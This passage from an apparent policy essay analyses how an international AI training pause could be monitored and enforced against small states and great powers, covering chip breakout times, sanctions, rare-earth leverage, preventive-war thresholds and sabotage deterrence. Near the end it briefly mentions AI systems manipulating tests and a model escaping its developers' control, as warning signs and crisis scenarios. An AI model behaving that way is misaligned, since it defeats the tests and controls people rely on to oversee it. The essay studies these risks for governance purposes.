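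Newer chips shorten these times, because satellites and electricity meters detect heat and power use, not H100-equivalents. If chips do twice as much work per watt every two years, and the computation needed for a training run falls to a third each year, the run's power use drops from 100 megawatts to 10 in about 1.6 years, compared with 2.1 years with no gain in chip efficiency. Stopping the production of new training chips would remove the part of the decline that comes from more efficient chips.

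Growth in the number of chips also shortens the warning time. In Gan's main example, two countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months, so each has sixteen times as much after two years. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but one that starts after two years needs only 5.74 months. The shorter the warning, the more the countries must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. By month 18.9, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them, and voluntary cooperation is no longer sustainable. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, cooperation never begins. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not a forecast, but they illustrate why an agreement that caps training and lets chips accumulate may weaken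 each month even if everyone complies.

Data centres also go up quickly. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, and that the fastest planned site of a gigawatt or so will take 12 months. A country that had the chips but no building could therefore complete a run like Astra's in eight to eighteen months. Sanctions have usually taken much longer to change a government's mind. Iran took about three years to accept nuclear limits after the toughest sanctions began, and Libya took seven to surrender the Lockerbie suspects. Once construction has begun, the useful part of a cut-off is denying chips, because a country that has to develop its own fabs first needs years.

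*AI breakout time* (2026) borrows its central idea from the 2015 nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. An AI agreement could set a similar target, but a ban on new chips would not meet it in a country that already has 100,000 good ones, because a training run on those chips takes four to six months. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors switch off chips they cannot monitor, but a government that expelled the inspectors could switch the chips back on the same day. To guarantee a full year, the other parties would have to remove the chips from the country, or make them unusable, before any dispute began.

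## Enforcing an AI pause against small states and great powers

Other governments can remove a country's chips before a dispute begins only with its consent or by force. The United States and China together could probably take them from most countries, but neither could take them from the other without risking nuclear war. A forbidden training run could therefore lead to an air strike on a small state but little more than complaints against a great power.

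### A small state outside a US–China coalition

Suppose a country with cheap gas and a few thousand smuggled chips refuses to join a pause that the United States, China and the chip-making countries have signed. The coalition can start by offering incentives to join. MIRI suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, giving poorer members technical help, and having the large economies do most of the early monitoring. Countries that stayed out would get no advanced chips or chip-making machines, and members would refuse to import their AI services. The import ban would punish outsiders and protect the coalition. Without it, firms that ignored the limits could undercut firms that obeyed them, and the obedient firms would lobby their governments to leave.

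These offers will probably work best early, as threats of sanctions did against nuclear programmes, because a government that has not yet built a data centre has less to give up.

If offers and trade penalties failed, the United States and China could ask the Security Council for sanctions or force, and only Britain, France or Russia could veto the request. The coalition could also sabotage the target's AI project, seize shipments or bomb the site. The target could not retaliate in the same way, but it could attack a neighbour's oil terminal, spread its chips over many small buildings or recruit researchers from member countries. MIRI takes recruitment seriously because so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful of emigrants could matter.

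War would most likely start because an ally intervened. In June 2024 Russia and North Korea promised each other military help against an armed invasion. Russia could decide that this covers an air strike on a North Korean data centre, even though the wording may not. North Korea also has its own nuclear weapons, so it could respond forcefully despite its small economy. Against a country with neither a powerful ally nor nuclear weapons, the main danger is that a strike would not resolve the dispute. The United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran eight months later.

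The pause could also collapse without any fighting. Finke imagines an outsider that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, after which members want to leave to stay ahead. Finke recommends a four-month notice period, a third of what MIRI's draft requires, so that members could resume training before the outsider finished its data centre. That would avoid the need for bombing but end the pause.

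### A breach by the United States or China

If the United States or China broke the agreement, it could veto any Security Council action, and smaller members could do little by themselves. The other great power could publish its evidence, resume its own training, cut off trade, sabotage the project or attack it. Washington could withhold chips, software and dollar payments, while China could withhold rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, weapons and advanced chips. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

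China has already used this kind of pressure against technology controls. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its limits on chip technology, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after new American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them.

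On 29 September 2025 the United States announced that it would extend its trade blacklist to firms majority-owned by listed Chinese companies (Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile*). Ten days later China set out much broader controls, under which a foreign company would need Chinese permission to ship a product between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 per cent of it. China would refuse permission for military users (Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*). The United States had used the same technique in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei.

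President Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and a complete ban on critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. On 30 October, three weeks after China's announcement, he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended its October rules and its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports for about a year. The United States postponed its rule on subsidiaries and cut tariffs by ten percentage points.

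Each side kept some of its older controls. Nvidia's best chips remained off limits to China, and China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April. Its rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were still about 20 per cent below the 2022–2024 average, according to Channel 24's *Торгова війна на паузі*. The truce has survived Washington's tightening of its chip rules on 16 November 2026. Eight days later, China extended its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban, though only until late January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China still prohibits exports for American military use.

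China's pressure worked on the chip controls themselves, which is discouraging for an AI pause. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that letting Nvidia sell the H20 to China again was part of the negotiations over rare-earth magnets. A government could likewise trade away a cut-off meant to enforce a pause. Before starting a cut-off, a coalition would need its own rare-earth stockpiles and refineries, and refineries take years to build.

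More encouragingly, neither country used force, and both accepted a deal within weeks. But their dispute was over trade and a gradual technological advantage, and neither government appeared to believe the other was about to become permanently dominant.

### When waiting looks worse than fighting

A government whose rival was close to superintelligence would face an extreme commitment problem, because a rival that no longer feared retaliation would have no reason to keep its promises. Analysts disagree about how likely an attack would be. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) at the high end and a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette at the low end.

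In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not end the rival's programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like harmless computing. But Rendall et al. think a government might accept the danger, as Kennedy did in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Better evidence about a rival's AI could therefore make a deliberate attack more likely, even though it could also prevent a mistaken one.

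The condition for attacking can account for doubtful evidence. Suppose a government has an even chance of winning a war today, and the present accounts for a tenth of the stake's value. If its suspicion about the rival is wrong, its chance of winning stays the same. If the suspicion is right, the rival will soon be able to win any war at no cost. The table shows how sure the government must be before war looks better than the best peace it could hope for.

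| Share of the stake each side loses in a war now | Value of war now | Value of peace if the suspicion is wrong | Value of peace if it is right | Confidence needed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 44% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 68% |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 93% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | It never attacks |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the expected harm from a war matters. A government that expects nuclear retaliation will attack only if it is nearly certain its suspicion is right, if it attacks at all. One that thinks it can disable a data centre with a cyberattack or a few conventional missiles may act on a suspicion that is probably wrong. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly warns that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to provoke full retaliation.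 A leader who misjudges that risk could start a nuclear war on weak evidence.

Much also depends on whether superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, whose account of commitment problems underlies this argument, expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If the rival would still lose 0.35 of the stake in a later war, the government in the third row would never attack. But Fearon's view would discourage an attack only if frightened leaders shared it.

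### A coalition without China or without the United States

An American-led pause without China would include most of the important chip suppliers, but China could keep training on the chips it had. The coalition could refuse to sell China more chips and offer trade or access to AI in return for joining. China could withhold minerals and continue training. With Chinese developers only months behind, members would soon have to choose between leaving the pause, accepting a Chinese lead and using force.

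Taiwan is the most likely place for such a war to begin. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more dangerous. China would gain less by seizing the island's chip factories than Japan hoped to gain from the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, because the factories depend on Dutch machines, imported chemicals and engineers who might refuse to work. But an invasion would cut off the supply of chips to China's rivals, and China would have less to lose by stopping production if it had already lost access to Taiwanese chips.

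A pause coalition that included China, Europe and much of Asia but not the United States would have less leverage over the chip supply than its membership suggests. ASML builds the light sources for its best machines in California, and Washington could also impose tariffs and financial sanctions or threaten to stop defending countries that took part. US allies would probably not maintain a cut-off for long, so the coalition would be more likely to break up than to go to war.

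The military danger would come from China, which would have stopped training while its strongest rival continued. If Chinese leaders thought the Americans were close to superintelligence, they would face the choice in the table, and their own pause would have put them further behind. They could leave the agreement and resume training, but if they thought it was too late to catch up, they might see an attack as their only option.

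### How far shared danger could replace enforcement

Katzke and Futerman think an agreement between the great powers would need very little enforcement. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and governments know it. On those assumptions, they argue, racing invites attack by rivals, makes loss of control more likely and threatens democracy even in the country that wins. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody builds it and should race only if it expects the other to race, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma.

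Katzke and Futerman's example, read as their text requires, gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Inspections could therefore miss a good deal of cheating and still provide enough trust. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understood the danger, fear of conflict might be the only enforcement they needed.

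The argument depends on leaders believing that winning would be almost as bad as losing. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent risk that China will build it if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. To change its mind, an agreement would have to convince it that the chance of secret Chinese development was below 10 per cent. Inspectors would find that standard far harder to meet than one in nine.

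*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which each state expects to lose by racing, but races because it expects to lose more by coming second. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work in this model because they don't change those incentives.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect fear to restrain most governments. They think leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill everyone would want to help enforce a ban. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, cites North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of other countries but has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. But a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of extinction might gamble. Yudkowsky and Soares want the other powers to tell such a leader plainly that they would use force,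 and to use it if necessary. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter".

The case for making the threat public is that a secret threat deters nobody, and a government that learns of it too late may already have invested too much to stop. If the leading powers all declared that they regarded superintelligence as a danger to their survival, few small countries would want to test them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the threat still depends on outsiders being able to detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. The threat is also much less believable against a nuclear power, and some governments knowingly accept the risk of war, as Germany did in 1917 and Japan in 1941.

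Finke's view seems the most realistic if the United States or China breaks the agreement. Finke expects that, unless the parties have shared off-switches for each other's data centres, material penalties will have little effect on a great power, and the main consequence of cheating will be damage to its reputation. That damage could be considerable, because other countries might refuse to sign trade or security agreements with a government that had secretly broken a treaty about human survival. But Finke notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which is uncertain. A government that expected to dominate all the others would care much less about its reputation.

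### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They expect states to restrain one another even without a treaty. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage should discourage it from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

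Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They note that intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology and that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground. Their main red line is fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Governments would discuss that line beforehand and respond to violations in stages. Hendrycks and Khoja also think deterrence could lead to inspections, because a government is more likely to admit inspectors if it fears how rivals would respond to a refusal. This is their most persuasive argument, because deterrence gives hostile governments a reason to cooperate before they trust each other.

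Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a laboratory can automate its research gradually, so that no single step seems worth a war. A developer can rebuild a damaged data centre or move the training elsewhere. Threats of retaliation can also deter the saboteur. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that sabotage was riskier than American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need every feature of nuclear deterrence, because it relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards.

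Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives up its AI programme under threat loses much the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting the programme would be expensive and would slow research, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal the state's intentions. But this mostly supports the claim that threats would delay superintelligence, rather than the stronger claim that they would prevent it.

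Any delay might be short. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect deterrence to work only until hardware and algorithms improve, after which escalation becomes plausible. They say they cannot determine whether deterrence or an unrestricted race carries the higher risk of nuclear war. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's agreement, warns that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. Nobody has seen such a process, so governments would choose red lines without knowing how much warning those lines would provide.

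### War or lasting repression

Wildeford and Delaney are among those who fear that coercion over AI could lead to nuclear war. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, share this concern about sabotage. They rate the danger of war as "High" if states rely on sabotage and "Low" under an internationally agreed halt. Both work for MIRI and favour a halt, and the ratings are their own judgments. The "Low" rating applies to a halt that countries have coordinated, so it gives little guidance about what would happen if a great power refused to join or broke the agreement.

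Other critics worry about how such an agreement would affect the people living under it. In 2023 the Australian AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and could undo social gains made since the Enlightenment. He was writing about regulation within countries, but a global pause would require more surveillance than licensing does.

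MIRI's own proposals give this argument some support. Members would make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach, publish or assist banned research anywhere. Auditors would work inside selected organisations and interview researchers. Scientists could face arrest even after moving to a country outside the agreement. As algorithms improved, governments might have to monitor smaller computers and more people. Police and intelligence agencies could also use these powers against journalists or political opponents.

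Barnett and Scher accept part of the concern. They rate the danger of lasting authoritarianism or other harmful conditions under a halt as "Mid", higher than their ratings for war or loss of control, and say that the necessary safety research could take decades. MIRI answers that governments already restrict nuclear research and the travel of some scientists. The comparison is fair while the rules affect a few thousand specialists, but less fair if they reach ordinary programmers.

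One possible safeguard is a fixed time limit, after which members would vote on whether to continue the agreement. Governments would have to defend their powers again at each renewal. But Finke points out that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its final years preparing to expand as soon as it did.

### Lowering the risk

Governments could agree beforehand on what counts as dangerous progress. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests warning signs such as AI systems doing more of their own research, trying to manipulate tests, or suddenly using much more computing power. Developers would have to slow or stop particular work when one of these signs appeared. If the thresholds are set early enough, a breach will have shifted the balance of power only slightly by the time other governments notice it, and they will have time to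 try something milder than an attack. Early thresholds also catch more harmless projects, so the first penalty for crossing one should be small.

Shared evidence would reduce mistaken attacks. Suppose one suspicious site in twenty hides a forbidden training run, and an intelligence agency detects 90 per cent of these runs but also raises a false alarm at 10 per cent of innocent sites. After one alarm, the chance of a violation is 32 per cent. A second, independent alarm raises it to 81 per cent, and a third to 97 per cent. But two agencies that study the same satellite pictures are not independent, so evidence from an inspector inside the building adds far more than the agreement of another ally that has seen the same pictures.

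An innocent government may still refuse an inspection because inspectors could learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military AI systems away from the large clusters that inspectors need to see. If governments did this before a crisis, a refusal would be stronger evidence of cheating.

An enforcer also needs to convince its target that it only wants to stop the forbidden project. Patell and Guest study the similar problem of how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Public promises are weak because breaking them might bring enormous gains, and a later government might have different aims. But a rival that is unsure whether America can achieve dominance, or would abuse it, needs less reassurance than one that is certain of both. An enforcer's promise to limit its aims could likewise help even if the target didn't completely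 believe it, especially if the enforcer kept its forces too small for an invasion.

Crisis channels help when governments have misunderstood each other. The direct line that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could let either government tell the other that a cyberattack came from criminals, or that a model had escaped its developers' control. The message also has to reach the people with the weapons, and in 1962 Washington's description of its submarine signals apparently did not. A channel helps less when one government thinks the other is lying, and they would then need inspections to settle the matter.

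*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), from RAND, proposes making the AI industry more resilient so that rivals would gain less by attacking it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr), also from RAND, recommends mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. This advice conflicts with MAIM, which requires data centres to remain vulnerable. It would also make a pause harder to enforce, because a data centre that can survive an attack is harder to shut down if its owner cheats. Governments could protect power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems without protecting the largest training sites, though those sites may share an electricity supply with the protected systems.

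Countries that could never threaten a great power with force can still put pressure on its companies. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, to admit AI products to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. Companies would have a commercial reason to comply even if their own government did not require it, and refusing to buy an AI service gives no state a right of self-defence. The United States could still retaliate with tariffs. The market rules would not affect a secret government project, or a company that kept its most dangerous model for internal research and sold only safer ones.
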